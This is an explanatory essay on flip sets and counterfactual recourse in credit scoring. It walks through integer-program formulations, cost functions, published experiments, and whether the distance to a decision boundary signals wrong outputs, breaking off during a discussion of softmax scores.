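# Flip sets and counterfactual recourse: what they show about how far to trust a model's output

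## What is a flip set, and what does it mean to be confident in an output?

A flip set is a list of changes a person could make to their own data, each of which would reverse a predictive model's decision about them. The idea comes from research on credit scoring, where lenders use a model to approve or refuse applications. Flip sets are a type of counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. People look to them for advice on what to do next and for some sense of how far to trust the output.

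Take a loan applicant with five credit cards, $3,250 of debt, no savings account and no retirement account. The model's output is a refusal. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, offer this hypothetical flip set for such a person:

| Feature to change | Current value | Required value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of credit cards | 5 | 3 |
| Current debt | $3,250 | $1,000 |
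| Savings account and retirement account | neither | both |

The changes in any one row are enough for approval. For example, the applicant could close two cards or pay off $2,250. Only the last row combines two changes.

The model here is a classifier, which assigns each input to a class, "approve" or "refuse". Ustun and colleagues work with the simplest kind, a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature (each item of data about the person) by a weight, adds the results into a score, and approves anyone whose score reaches a threshold. To see where the table's rows come from, suppose the applicant is 20 points short and use some made-up weights: each credit card subtracts 10 points, each $1,125 of debt subtracts another 10, and each of the two accounts adds 10. Every row of the table then raises the score by exactly 20 points. Closing one card and opening a savings account would also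 raise it by 20, but the table leaves that out, because a short flip set may not list every option.

The classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which it switches from one class to the other. In this example, the boundary consists of all the combinations of cards, debt and accounts that score exactly at the threshold. If the lender lowered the threshold by 20 points, this applicant would be approved without changing anything, and if the lender raised it far enough, the applicant could have no feasible way to qualify.

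None of the changes in the table require the applicant to be older. Age may affect the score, but it is an immutable feature, meaning that the person cannot change it. Debt is an actionable feature because the person can change it. Some features fall in between. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Marital status can change, though Ustun and colleagues think a model should not treat it as actionable. They define recourse as a person's ability to obtain the desired output from a fixed model by changing actionable features. The assumption that the model is fixed matters because, as Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, the advice holds only if the lender is still using the same classifier when the applicant comes back.

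### How the search for a counterfactual works

The standard formulation is slightly older than that table. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, start from a sentence a bank might send: you earn £30,000 and we refused you a loan; at £45,000 we would have offered you one. To find such a sentence for any trained model, they solve

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x_i, x')$$

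Here $x_i$ is the person's actual data, and $x'$ is the altered version the search is looking for. The model is $f_w$, with its trained weights $w$ fixed, so $f_w(x')$ is the model's output for the altered data. The output the person wants is $y'$. The squared term penalizes missing that output, and the distance $d(x_i, x')$ penalizes differences from the person's actual data. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the miss counts compared with the distance.

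To see the trade-off, suppose the applicant's output is 0.30, the target is 0.50, and each unit of distance raises the output by 0.10. With $\lambda$ at 25 or below, the best answer is to change nothing, which leaves the output at 0.30. At $\lambda = 100$, the best answer is a move of 1.5 units, which brings the output to 0.45. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, it is a move of 1.95 units, which brings the output to 0.495. As $\lambda$ grows, the best move approaches 2 units, the smallest change that reaches the target. This is why the formula maximises over $\lambda$. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for $x'$ repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to the target.

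The answer depends heavily on $d$. They suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person in the data is from the median value, and then adding up the results. A change of a given size therefore counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. This choice of $d$ also tends to leave most features unchanged, which makes the answer easier to read.

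Without a weighted distance, a counterfactual can include impossible values. In one example, a small neural network predicted first-year law school grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. It placed a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48.0 above the mean. With plain squared distance, the closest counterfactual that brought the prediction down to the mean included a grade average of −1.6, which no student can have. With the weighted distance, and the same network and student, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

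For two Black students in the same demonstration, the closest counterfactual changed the exam score and also changed the student's race to white. This helps an auditor by showing that the network's output depended on race, but it is worthless as advice. It also illustrates a caution from Wachter and colleagues that a counterfactual describes what the model "believes", which need not match reality. Their example is a person who trusts others for being Capricorns. It is true that this person would stop trusting someone on learning that they had a different birthday, but that is no evidence about who deserves trust.

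The 2017 paper was partly an argument about European data protection law, which has since moved some way towards the paper's position. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. The court added that merely handing over the algorithm is not a sufficient explanation.

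### From one counterfactual to a flip set

The word "flipset" comes from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Spangher and Ustun, 2018), a short workshop paper with the same title as the 2019 one. It means a list of actionable changes that would flip a classifier's prediction. The two-word spelling is now also common. Lenders in the United States must send people they refuse a notice with the principal reason, but these notices often contain nothing a person can act on. Spangher and Ustun had in mind including a flip set with the notice, so that people would also receive changes they could act on.

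A flip set differs from a single counterfactual in two ways. It has several items, because any one item may be impossible for a reason that only the applicant knows. For example, two of the applicant's five cards may belong to a joint account with a parent. Every item is also actionable, so "be white" and "be ten years younger" can never appear. An integer program, a search over discrete options, finds the items one after another. An item guarantees approval only if the applicant's other features stay the same.

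The first difference is minor, because Wachter and colleagues had already recommended giving people several diverse counterfactuals. Actionability is the clearer difference, since nothing in their formula prevents the search from changing immutable features. Spangher and Ustun also objected that the earlier method considers only differences between people in the training data. This does not seem true of the method in the 2017 paper, which starts its search from random values and can end at a point that matches none of them.

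The distinction was already fading by 2020. Verma and colleagues reviewed 39 papers on generating counterfactuals and noted that recent methods had incorporated actionability. Since then the requirements have become stricter. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (2026) counts a counterfactual as feasible only if it is actionable and respects causal constraints between features. It uses "recourse" for the recommended change itself, which must also be small and alter few features.

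The loan applicant's flip set doesn't account for how changing one feature affects others. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the example of income, which affects savings, and points out that a counterfactual specifies what must be different but not how to get there. An applicant who pays off $2,250 has to find the money somewhere, and emptying or closing another account may lower the score again. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) goes further and treats counterfactuals without a causal model mainly as tools for auditing and debugging, not for advice.

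### Four things that "confidence" can mean

Suppose the applicant or the loan officer asks instead whether the refusal is right. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) observes that people who use a model as a black box cannot tell how confident to be in any individual output. But "confident" can refer to the model's score, the chance that the output is correct, the stability of the output under small changes, or what the user believes.

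The model's own score is the easiest measure of confidence to obtain. Many classifiers convert their raw scores into probabilities, and the confidence score is usually the probability given to the predicted class. If the model puts this applicant's chance of default at 0.8 and refuses the application, its confidence score for "will default" is 0.8. This number comes from the model's own arithmetic, and a badly trained model produces such numbers as readily as a good one.

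Whether the output is correct depends on the world, in this case on whether the applicant would in fact default. Calibration connects the two. Take 100 applicants to whom the model gives a 0.8 probability of default. If about 80 of them would default, the model is calibrated at that score. If only 60 would, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a reader who takes 0.8 at face value will trust the refusals too much. (For refused applicants a lender can rarely check this directly, since nobody can default on a loan they never received.)

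Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, ran nearly 2,000 experiments on methods that aim to improve calibration by correcting a model's probabilities after training. In the 832 experiments closest to credit scoring, which used mostly classical models and two-class tabular data, no method consistently improved on leaving the probabilities alone. The best method won about 60% of its comparisons with the other options, and the uncorrected probabilities won about half. In 13 experiments on two-class image recognition, the uncorrected probabilities won fewer than 20%. The tabular result is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that a particular lender's scores are calibrated. Language models can also state their confidence in words, and Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found current ones overconfident on average, most of all on hard tasks.

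Even perfect calibration only makes the average right across a group, and the individuals in it can have different risks. The 100 applicants at 0.8 could be 50 people with a 95% risk of default and 50 with a 65% risk, so refusal is much safer for the first 50 than for the others. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) makes the same point using predictions at 70%, where calibration alone cannot separate the easy cases from the hard ones. In the extreme case, if 20% of all applicants default, a model that outputs 0.2 for everybody is calibrated but useless for choosing among them.

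An output's stability is how much would have to change before the output did. The change can be in the input, which is what flip sets describe. For example, an applicant who would be approved with $10 less debt has a less stable refusal than one who would need $2,250 less. Flip points, which are inputs exactly on the decision boundary, serve a similar purpose for neural networks. The change can also be in the model, because slightly different training data would have produced slightly different weights.

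*Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2026) distinguishes stability from ordinary uncertainty. Uncertainty measures estimate how much doubt there is about a prediction. The paper's robustness measures estimate how much error in the model the prediction could absorb, regardless of how much error there actually is. The paper widens a neighbourhood of altered models around the trained one until some model inside it gives a different class, and takes the width at that point as the measure.

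To test whether robustness is related to correctness, they took 14 public datasets, discarded predictions starting with the least reliable, and averaged the accuracy of the rest. With a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic model, their better robustness measure ordered predictions best on 6 of the 14 datasets. That rose to 9 when they trained on only 50 examples and corrupted each feature value with a probability of 20%. On the two credit approval datasets, without these changes, robustness scored higher than the model's own probability on the German data (0.878 to 0.871) and lower on the Australian data (0.882 to 0.923). So robustness carries some information about correctness, but it is a different quantity, and whether it orders predictions better than the model's probability depends on the dataset.

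A user's confidence in an output is warranted when it matches the chance that the output is right, but explanations can raise that confidence without changing the chance. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations of an AI's answers raised participants' confidence but did not make them more accurate than the answers alone did. In earlier experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models, and the models' own confidence was better calibrated than the people's.

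All four can differ for a single applicant. The model's score may be 0.8 while 60% of people with that score default, the refusal may flip if the applicant pays off $2,250, and the loan officer may feel certain. Building a flip set requires only the model, the applicant's data and a decision about which changes are allowed. It uses no information about who repaid a loan beyond the records used to train the model. A flip set can therefore show directly how stable an output is under the changes it lists, but establishing any link to correctness requires experiments that compare flips with true outcomes.

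## How is a flip set computed, and what does it prove?

To build a flip set, a computer looks for the cheapest change that would get a person approved, rules out that combination of features, and looks again. Ustun and colleagues write each search as an optimisation problem. For a person with features $x$ and a linear classifier $f$ that outputs +1 for "approve" and −1 for "refuse", the problem is

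$$\min_{a}\ \mathrm{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = +1, \quad a \in A(x)$$

The action $a$ lists a change for every feature, with zero for those that stay the same. The action set $A(x)$ contains every action open to this person, so it excludes any action that changes an immutable feature. This formula requires the prediction to flip, whereas the formula of Wachter and colleagues only penalises missing the target.

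Take a lender whose score is

$$z = -4 + 0.5\,I - L + 0.2\,H$$

where $I$ is income in tens of thousands of dollars, $L$ is the number of late payments on record and $H$ is years of credit history. The lender approves anyone whose score is zero or more.

An applicant earns $50,000 and has two late payments and five years of history. The score is −4 + 2.5 − 2 + 1 = −2.5, so the lender refuses. Suppose history is fixed, but income can rise and late payments can drop off the record. Removing both late payments adds 2 points and brings the score to −0.5, which is still a refusal. Raising income to $100,000 adds 2.5 points and just reaches the threshold. An income of $60,000 with no late payments also works, as does an income of $80,000 with one late payment.

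### The integer program, line by line

Integer programming deals with problems in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. It suits recourse because many changes come in whole units: nobody can go from five credit cards to half a card. For each actionable feature $j$, the user draws up a menu of possible changes $a_{j1}, a_{j2}, \ldots$ and works out the cost $c_{jk}$ of each one. In the example, let income rise by 1 to 7 units and late payments fall by 1 or 2. The program is then

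$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \mathrm{cost} = \sum_{j}\sum_{k} c_{jk}\, v_{jk} && (1)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{j} w_j a_j \ \ge\ -z && (2)\\
& a_j = \sum_{k} a_{jk}\, v_{jk} && (3)\\
& 1 = u_j + \sum_{k} v_{jk} && (4)
\end{aligned}$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$, $z$ is the person's current score, and every $u$ and $v$ is either 0 or 1. These are switches. Setting $v_{jk}$ to 1 means making change $k$ to feature $j$, and setting $u_j$ to 1 means leaving feature $j$ alone.

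Line (1) adds up the costs of the chosen changes. Since the program looks each cost up in a table, the cost function can have almost any shape.

Line (2) ensures that the prediction flips. The applicant is 2.5 points short, so the line becomes $0.5\,a_I - a_L \ge 2.5$. History cannot change, so it has no variable and affects the line only through the current score.

Line (3) turns the switches into an amount. For late payments it reads $a_L = -1\,v_{L1} - 2\,v_{L2}$.

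Line (4) allows exactly one choice for each feature, counting "no change" as a choice. Without it, a solver could select both "one fewer" and "two fewer" and remove three late payments from a person who has two.

The example has only 24 combinations (eight incomes times three numbers of late payments), few enough to check by hand. One dataset used by Ustun and colleagues has eight actionable features, which allow up to about 50 quadrillion combinations. Integer programming solvers don't have to check each one, because they can discard whole groups that cannot flip the prediction or cannot beat the best action found so far. In Ustun and colleagues' experiments, a commercial solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

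### What a change costs

Adding a dollar of income and removing a late payment have no common unit. Ustun and colleagues therefore measure both in percentiles of the population that the lender serves. If $Q_j$ gives the percentile of a value of feature $j$ as a fraction, their first cost function, the maximum percentile shift, is

$$\max_{j}\ \bigl|\,Q_j(x_j + a_j) - Q_j(x_j)\,\bigr|$$

Only the largest change counts. The authors recommend it for auditing a model, because the result is easy to read: if the cheapest action costs 0.25, the person cannot flip the prediction without moving some feature by at least 25 percentiles. (To use it, the program replaces line (1) with one constraint per feature, which keeps the total cost at or above the cost of that feature's change.)

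For building flip sets they recommend the total log-percentile shift:

$$\sum_{j} \log\left(\frac{1 - Q_j(x_j)}{1 - Q_j(x_j + a_j)}\right)$$

This formula adds up all the changes and gives a higher cost to progress near the top. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile costs 0.69, while moving from the 50th to the 55th costs 0.11. The published formula has the fraction inverted, which would make both costs negative, so the version here follows the paper's own example. For a feature that people need to lower, such as late payments, the percentile has to count from the other end, or the cost would again be negative.

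Suppose that incomes of $50,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $100,000 are at the 50th, 60th, 75th and 85th percentiles. Suppose also that two, one and no late payments are at the 10th, 20th and 40th, counting fewer as better. The applicant's three options then cost:

| Action | Maximum percentile shift | Total log-percentile shift |
|---|---|---|
| Income to $100,000 | 0.35 | 1.20 |
| No late payments, income to $60,000 | 0.30 | **0.63** |
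| One late payment, income to $80,000 | **0.25** | 0.81 |

The two functions rank different actions as easiest. Under the maximum, a second change adds no effort if it is smaller than the first, which favours spreading the effort across several changes. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) object in *CERBO* that effort often adds up, since raising income and reducing debt together takes more effort than doing either alone.

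Neither function measures real difficulty. By default, both treat a percentile of income as no harder to gain than a percentile of any other feature, although an expert can reweight the features. Percentiles also give odd results when many people share a value. On Adult, a dataset of US census records, Hossain and colleagues found that a smoothed version of the percentile rated the difficulty of raising capital gains from 0 to 1 at 0.0003. Their method appeared to give 99.9% of people a favourable outcome or a sufficiently easy way to get one, and they chose not to count the result.

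### From the cheapest action to a list

With the log-percentile cost, the solver's first answer for the applicant is to have no late payments and earn $60,000. To get a different answer, the procedure adds a constraint and solves again. If $S$ is the set of features that the last answer changed, and $d$ is the number of features that the program can change, the new constraint is

$$\sum_{j \notin S} u_j + \sum_{j \in S} (1 - u_j) \ \le\ d - 1$$

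The left side counts the features that a new answer treats the same way as the old one, either changing them again or leaving them alone again. Keeping this count below $d$ means the new answer must treat at least one feature differently.

In the example, the first answer changed both features, so the second answer can change at most one. The solver returns an income of $100,000. After another constraint rules out changing income alone, only late payments remain, and they can add just 2 of the 2.5 points. The program has no solution and the loop stops with two items. (The user can also stop it earlier, after a chosen number of items.)

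The third option, one late payment and $80,000, never appears because it changes the same two features as the first item and scores higher on the cost function. If the cost function were the maximum percentile shift, it would have appeared instead of the $60,000 option. A complete flip set therefore covers every combination of features that works, but gives only one set of values for each, selected by the cost function. An applicant who can clear one late payment but not two would not learn from this flip set that $80,000 is enough.

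The constraint rules out only the exact combination, so a list can also contain near-duplicates. Ustun and colleagues printed a flip set for a credit card customer whose most recent payment was $0. Under one item, paying $790 would be enough. Under another, the customer would pay $775 and have one fewer month of low spending.

### When the program has no solution

If the solver's first run finds no solution, this proves that no action in the action set leads to approval, because the solver has excluded every combination. Most methods for finding counterfactuals cannot prove this, since their search may miss an action that exists. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) still describes *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* as a method that finds the best action overall and can certify when no action exists.

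For a linear classifier whose features can change independently, anyone can check the certificate by hand. A newcomer with the same income and late payments as the applicant but no credit history is 3.5 points short. If the action set caps income at $70,000, the best permitted changes add 1 point for income and 2 for late payments, a total of 3, so the newcomer has no recourse. If the cap were $80,000, the total would be exactly 3.5 and the newcomer would have recourse.

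By the same reasoning, using a menu of values does not weaken the certificate as long as the menu includes both ends of each feature's range, because only the best permitted value of each feature matters. A coarse menu can still overstate the cost, but the error shrinks as the steps get smaller.

The ceiling in this example shows how much the result depends on the action set, which someone has to choose. If the set includes changes a person can't make, a finding of "no recourse" still holds, because a person with fewer options cannot do better, but a finding that recourse exists may be wrong. For example, *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* points out that people may be able to change two features separately but not together. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends auditing with constraints that nobody could dispute, and using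 the results to flag harmful models but not to declare a model safe.

An action set that is too narrow causes the opposite error. The example treats credit history as fixed, but it grows while the applicant waits for late payments to drop off the record. If that takes two and a half years, the applicant's history grows to 7.5 years and the score reaches zero without any rise in income. The program's result that clearing late payments alone would fail was true only because the action set held credit history fixed.

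Recourse can sometimes be guaranteed without a search. Ustun and colleagues prove that a linear classifier gives everyone recourse if it uses only actionable features and approves at least some people, because a refused person could in principle copy the values of someone it approves. When features have limits, one immutable feature can be enough to break this guarantee. A model also technically provides recourse if someone must go from $50,000 to $1 million to be approved, so Ustun and colleagues consider how difficult the changes are as well as whether they are feasible.

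### Three experiments on credit data

In 2019 Ustun and colleagues used the program in three experiments to test how ordinary decisions in building and deploying a model affect recourse. All three used logistic regression, a linear classifier that also outputs a probability.

The first experiment used records of 30,000 credit card customers, with 16 features, to train nine models to predict who would default on an upcoming payment. The models differed only in the strength of their regularisation, here a penalty on the size of the weights that removes features by pushing some weights to zero. The integer program was then solved for everyone in the training data whom each model refused. Test error changed little across the nine models, but as the penalty grew, the median person with recourse went from having to move some feature by at least 20 percentiles to at least 39.

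The weakly penalised models gave everyone recourse, while the strongly penalised ones left some people with none, because fewer actionable features remained. By repeating the audit with different action sets, the authors traced the problem to an immutable feature that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. They suggest replacing it with a feature for recent defaults, which can change over time. A developer who looks only at test error would not notice this difference in recourse, though the authors don't claim that regularisation generally reduces recourse.

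The second experiment imitated a known problem in credit scoring. Young adults often lack the credit history to get loans, so lenders have little data on them for training models. The experiment used data on 150,000 people, with 10 features, to predict financial distress within two years. The first model was trained on 112,500 people, and the second on the same group without the 14,380 who were under 35. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. The gap was smaller in other age groups.

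The experiment controlled for the most obvious differences that often make two models' costs hard to compare. Both models approved 10% of people, both audits used the same action set, and the percentiles came from the same 37,500 people, who were in neither model's training data. The missing young adults are therefore a convincing explanation for the gap in this dataset.

The flip sets from this experiment also contain strange advice. For a 28-year-old, the model trained on full data gave a flip set with four items, and one of the changes listed is to go from zero to one payment that is 60 to 89 days late. Both models had learned a positive weight for such payments (0.85 with full data and 0.34 without the under-35s), so being late raised the score. The integer program's output is correct, because the change does help to flip the prediction, but this doesn't show that the change makes the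 person more likely to repay.

The third experiment compared men and women in a German dataset of 1,000 bank customers with 26 features. The model was trained without gender, so a man and a woman with otherwise identical features would get identical predictions. Among people with the same true outcome and a similar predicted risk, the cost of recourse still differed between men and women. This can happen because the features the model does use are distributed differently between the two groups.

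The authors printed flip sets for one man and one woman with similar predicted risks. Each flip set includes an item that combines a smaller loan, a shorter loan term and having a telephone. Under that item, the woman would have to cut her loan from $7,432 to $912 and repay it in 7 months, while the man would have to cut his from $15,857 to $3,684 and repay it in 21. The two are not closely matched, because the man had asked for more than twice as much. This result is the weakest of the three. It shows that leaving out gender does not guarantee equal recourse, but a dataset of 1,000 people is small for estimating a gap between subgroups.

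### Linked features and non-linear models

The 2019 method has trouble with linked features. For example, nobody can add three years of account history without also getting three years older. The program allows extra constraints, but Kothari and colleagues treat the method as enforcing rules on one feature at a time. They tested it on logistic regression models for three credit datasets. On home equity loan data, it proposed an action for 85.9% of the people the model refused, but the action was impossible for 41.1% of all those refused. On the other two datasets, it proposed impossible actions for 40.7% and 2.2% of those refused.

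Their alternative is to list every combination of values that a person could reach and get the model's output for each. If every output is a refusal, the person's prediction is fixed, meaning that no permitted action can change it. In the loan example, the list would have 24 entries. The method works with any type of model because it only needs the outputs, but the features must take a limited number of values. On the home equity data, 22.3% of the people refused by a boosted-tree model and 31.3% of those refused by a random forest had fixed predictions. (Both models combine many small decision trees.) DiCE, a popular tool for generating counterfactuals, found none for 42.7% of the people refused by the boosted trees, although about half of them had recourse.

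*Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) extends these certificates to whole regions of the feature space. In the loan example with a $70,000 ceiling on income, the highest score anyone can reach is −0.5 plus 0.2 for each year of history. Anyone with less than two and a half years of history therefore cannot be approved, whatever their income or late payments. We can show this without a list of actual applicants. The method finds such regions automatically by looking for a set of constraints that contradict each other everywhere inside a region.

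Checking only the people in a dataset can miss these cases. Lawless and colleagues divided people in the home equity data into 155 groups by their immutable features. Judging by the training data, everyone had recourse in 91.6% of the groups, but the region method showed that this was true of only 54.2%. They also audited a sentencing risk score from Pennsylvania without any data on defendants. Two groups defined by age and gender could never be rated low-risk, even if every other feature could change. The region method works only for linear classifiers.

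Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, replace the full list of reachable points with a random sample, so their test also covers continuous features and any model they can query. The conclusion is weaker, however. If none of 299 sampled points flips the prediction, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the reachable points would. A person with one rare way to flip the prediction could still be counted as having none. They checked the test on the German data, where the true answers were known, using a looser 10% threshold. A sample of 30 points detected 88.0% of the unresponsive predictions and raised a false alarm in 0.1% of cases.

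They applied the test to models that predict rearrest, using records of 29,400 defendants from New York. The action set let defendants clear their prior arrests and take part in more programmes. Even so, 5,084 had fixed predictions, mainly because the model relied on age at release and drug abuse, which the action set treated as immutable. The paper reports this as 17.3% of the defendants predicted to reoffend, but 5,084 is 17.3% of the whole dataset, so the share among those predicted to reoffend may be higher.

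For tree-based models, exact answers are now practical. A tree tests whether a feature is above or below certain thresholds, so values between two neighbouring thresholds are interchangeable. If the trees split income only at $45,000, $62,000 and $90,000, a solver has four income ranges to consider. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) uses this to find counterfactuals that provably require the smallest change within a stated action set. It compares several kinds of exact solver on ten datasets. Constraint programming, which works by repeatedly ruling out impossible values, did best overall, though other solvers did better on some types of model. According to the paper, faster, approximate methods have sometimes recommended changes more than ten times larger than necessary. An applicant who gets such a recommendation might give up on a loan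 they could have got with a much smaller change.

Hossain and colleagues used an exact integer program to check whether 35,009 people refused by boosted-tree models had recourse. It took about 1 to 4 seconds per person and reached the 20-second time limit for only one. They count someone as having recourse only if the required percentile shifts add up to no more than a set limit, so a refusal they call final might still be reversible with larger shifts. They also offer a faster check that takes a millisecond or two. Any action it finds is guaranteed to work, but it can miss actions that exist. On the models they had trained for recourse, 79% of refused people had it, while the fast check confirmed it for 57%.

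The same researchers can also train a model to reach a requested rate of recourse. With a budget of 0.1 on the home equity data, an ordinary boosted-tree model was 72.8% accurate, and a search found an action within that budget for 9% of the people it refused. A model trained for recourse was 71.9% accurate, and 91% of the people it refused had such an action. At least on this dataset, most of the missing recourse came from how the developers had trained the model and was not needed to keep it accurate.

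*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, says counterfactuals are straightforward to compute for linear models but challenging for deep networks and large tree ensembles. Checking whether any permitted input leads to approval is the same kind of problem as verifying a network's safety. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that verifiers can solve it exactly for networks built from straight-line pieces, such as those with the common ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In practice, verifiers often save time by calculating bounds on the output instead. If even the upper bound is a refusal, the person has no recourse. Otherwise, the bounds may not show whether recourse exists.

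### What a flip set leaves out

Ustun and colleagues call their flip sets "abridged" because they show only some of the model's features. However, each item is guaranteed to work only if the other features stay the same. Suppose the applicant follows one item by raising their income to $100,000, but also makes another late payment. The score is then −1, and the lender refuses the applicant again.

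The paper suggests either listing the features that must not change or building in a margin. With an income of $120,000, for example, the applicant would still qualify after one more late payment. But the margin makes the advice harder to follow, and no margin covers every possible change.

In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) compute explanations that divide the features into those that change, those that must keep their current values and those that can take any value without undoing the flip. In the loan example, an income of $120,000 with late payments kept at two guarantees approval, however short the credit history. For boosted trees and ReLU networks, these explanations generally required changing no more features than those from popular methods that return a single altered input.

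Fuller flip sets would also reveal more about the model, which lenders may want to keep private. Ustun and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany that asked the public for data to reconstruct the credit score of Schufa, a credit bureau. Reconstruction would be easy in the loan example. The score has three weights and a constant, and multiplying all four by the same positive number changes no decision, so three suitable points on the decision boundary are enough to work out the whole rule. The applicant's two items both lie exactly on that boundary, and the third point could come from someone with a different length of credit history.

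Real models have more features, and real flip sets usually overshoot the boundary a little because the menu of changes moves in steps. One proposal is to calculate the minimum number of actions someone would need to reconstruct a model, so that a lender could judge the risk before deciding how much to disclose.

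## Does the distance to a flip show how likely an output is to be right?

The size of the smallest change that flips an output might also indicate whether the output is right. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary made this claim for neural networks, which the integer program for linear classifiers can't handle because their decision boundaries are curved. They found that a network's mistakes tend to lie close to the boundary, and concluded that distance to the boundary is a much better guide to correctness than the network's confidence score. Later tests support the finding about mistakes, but give much weaker support to the claim that distance is a better guide than the confidence score.

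### Finding the closest flip point

Suppose a network sorts tumours into malignant and benign, and let $p(x)$ be the probability it gives to "malignant" for an input $x$. A flip point is any input at which the two classes tie. The closest one is the solution to

$$\min_{\hat{x}} \|\hat{x} - x\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(\hat{x}) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The double bars stand for distance. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary put the features on comparable scales, then used ordinary straight-line distance. Several flip points can tie for closest, but there is only one smallest distance.

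A network with more than two classes has a boundary with each rival class. If $i$ is the predicted class and $j$ is a rival, a flip point between them must satisfy

$$p_i(\hat{x}) = p_j(\hat{x}) \quad \text{and} \quad p_i(\hat{x}) > p_k(\hat{x}) \ \text{ for every other class } k$$

For an image that the network classifies as a "3", the flip point with "8" is the nearest input at which 3 and 8 have equal scores and the other eight digits all score lower. Repeating the search for every digit other than 3 gives nine distances, and the smallest is the distance to a flip.

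The search follows the network's gradients, which measure how the outputs respond to small changes in each input feature. If a direct search from $x$ fails, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary alter the network so that $x$ lies on the boundary. They then change the network back in up to ten steps, starting each search from the flip point found in the previous step. In 2019 this took under a second on a laptop for images and tumour data, and about five seconds for census records, which mix numbers with categories.

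Finding the closest flip point is a non-convex problem, so a search can settle on a flip point that is closer than its neighbours but not the closest of all. Any point it finds is still a real flip point, so the true distance can be shorter than the reported one but never longer. An output can therefore be less stable than the reported distance suggests.

The precision of the distance estimate seems to matter little for spotting mistakes. Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, compared several ways of estimating the distance on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A crude method that processed 825 images a second separated right from wrong outputs almost as well as a careful one that processed 18. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that, around ordinary images, the boundary is only slightly farther away in many directions than at its closest point.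 One possible reason for the crude method's success is therefore that a search can miss the closest point and still get the distance about right. The same finding makes the closest flip point less special as an explanation, since many quite different changes would flip the output at nearly the same distance.

### Digits and tumours

A neural network's confidence score usually comes from the softmax function, which turns class scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary compared this score with the distance to a flip on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained two networks, each on half of the 60,000 training images, and computed flip points for all the images. Each network classified its own half perfectly and misclassified about 2.4% of the other half, for a total of roughly 1,450 mistakes.

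More than 73% of the mistakes had softmax scores of 80% or higher, yet almost all of them lay close to a flip point. One network classified an "8" as a "3" with a score of 98%. The image was only 0.16 from the boundary with "8", while the next nearest boundary, with "5", was 0.56 away and the farthest, with "4", was 2.16 away. (The units come from the 100 numbers used to summarise each image.) When a misclassified image lay close to a flip point, the digit across the nearest boundary was the correct one, apart from some ties. Someone checking the output would therefore get both a warning and a good second guess.

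The tumour data came from 569 breast masses, each described by 30 features. A fifth of the cases were held back for testing. In this test set, the mean distance to a flip point was 0.022 for wrong outputs and 0.103 for correct ones. Every wrong output had a softmax score of at least 97.4%, and the average score was above 99% for both correct and wrong outputs.

This result rests on only about six mistakes, because a fifth of 569 is about 114 cases and the network classified 94.7% of them correctly. The mean also doesn't show whether all six were close to the boundary. If five were at 0.006 and the sixth at 0.102, the mean would still be 0.022, but the sixth would be as far from the boundary as a typical correct output.

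Correct outputs can also lie close to the boundary. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found 9,463 images within 0.75 of a flip point in the half of MNIST that one network had learned perfectly. A user who distrusted every output that close to the boundary would have distrusted thousands of correct ones. These images were especially useful for training, since a new network trained only on them reached 97.9% accuracy on test images, compared with 96.2% for one trained on the same number of randomly chosen images.

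### Was the softmax score really uninformative?

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary concluded that "softmax cannot identify mistakes" because softmax scores ranged from 31% to 100% for mistakes and from 37% to 100% for correct outputs. But with tens of thousands of images, a few unusual cases are enough to make two ranges overlap. The scores were also uncalibrated, but scores that are far too high on average can still be lower for mistakes than for correct outputs.

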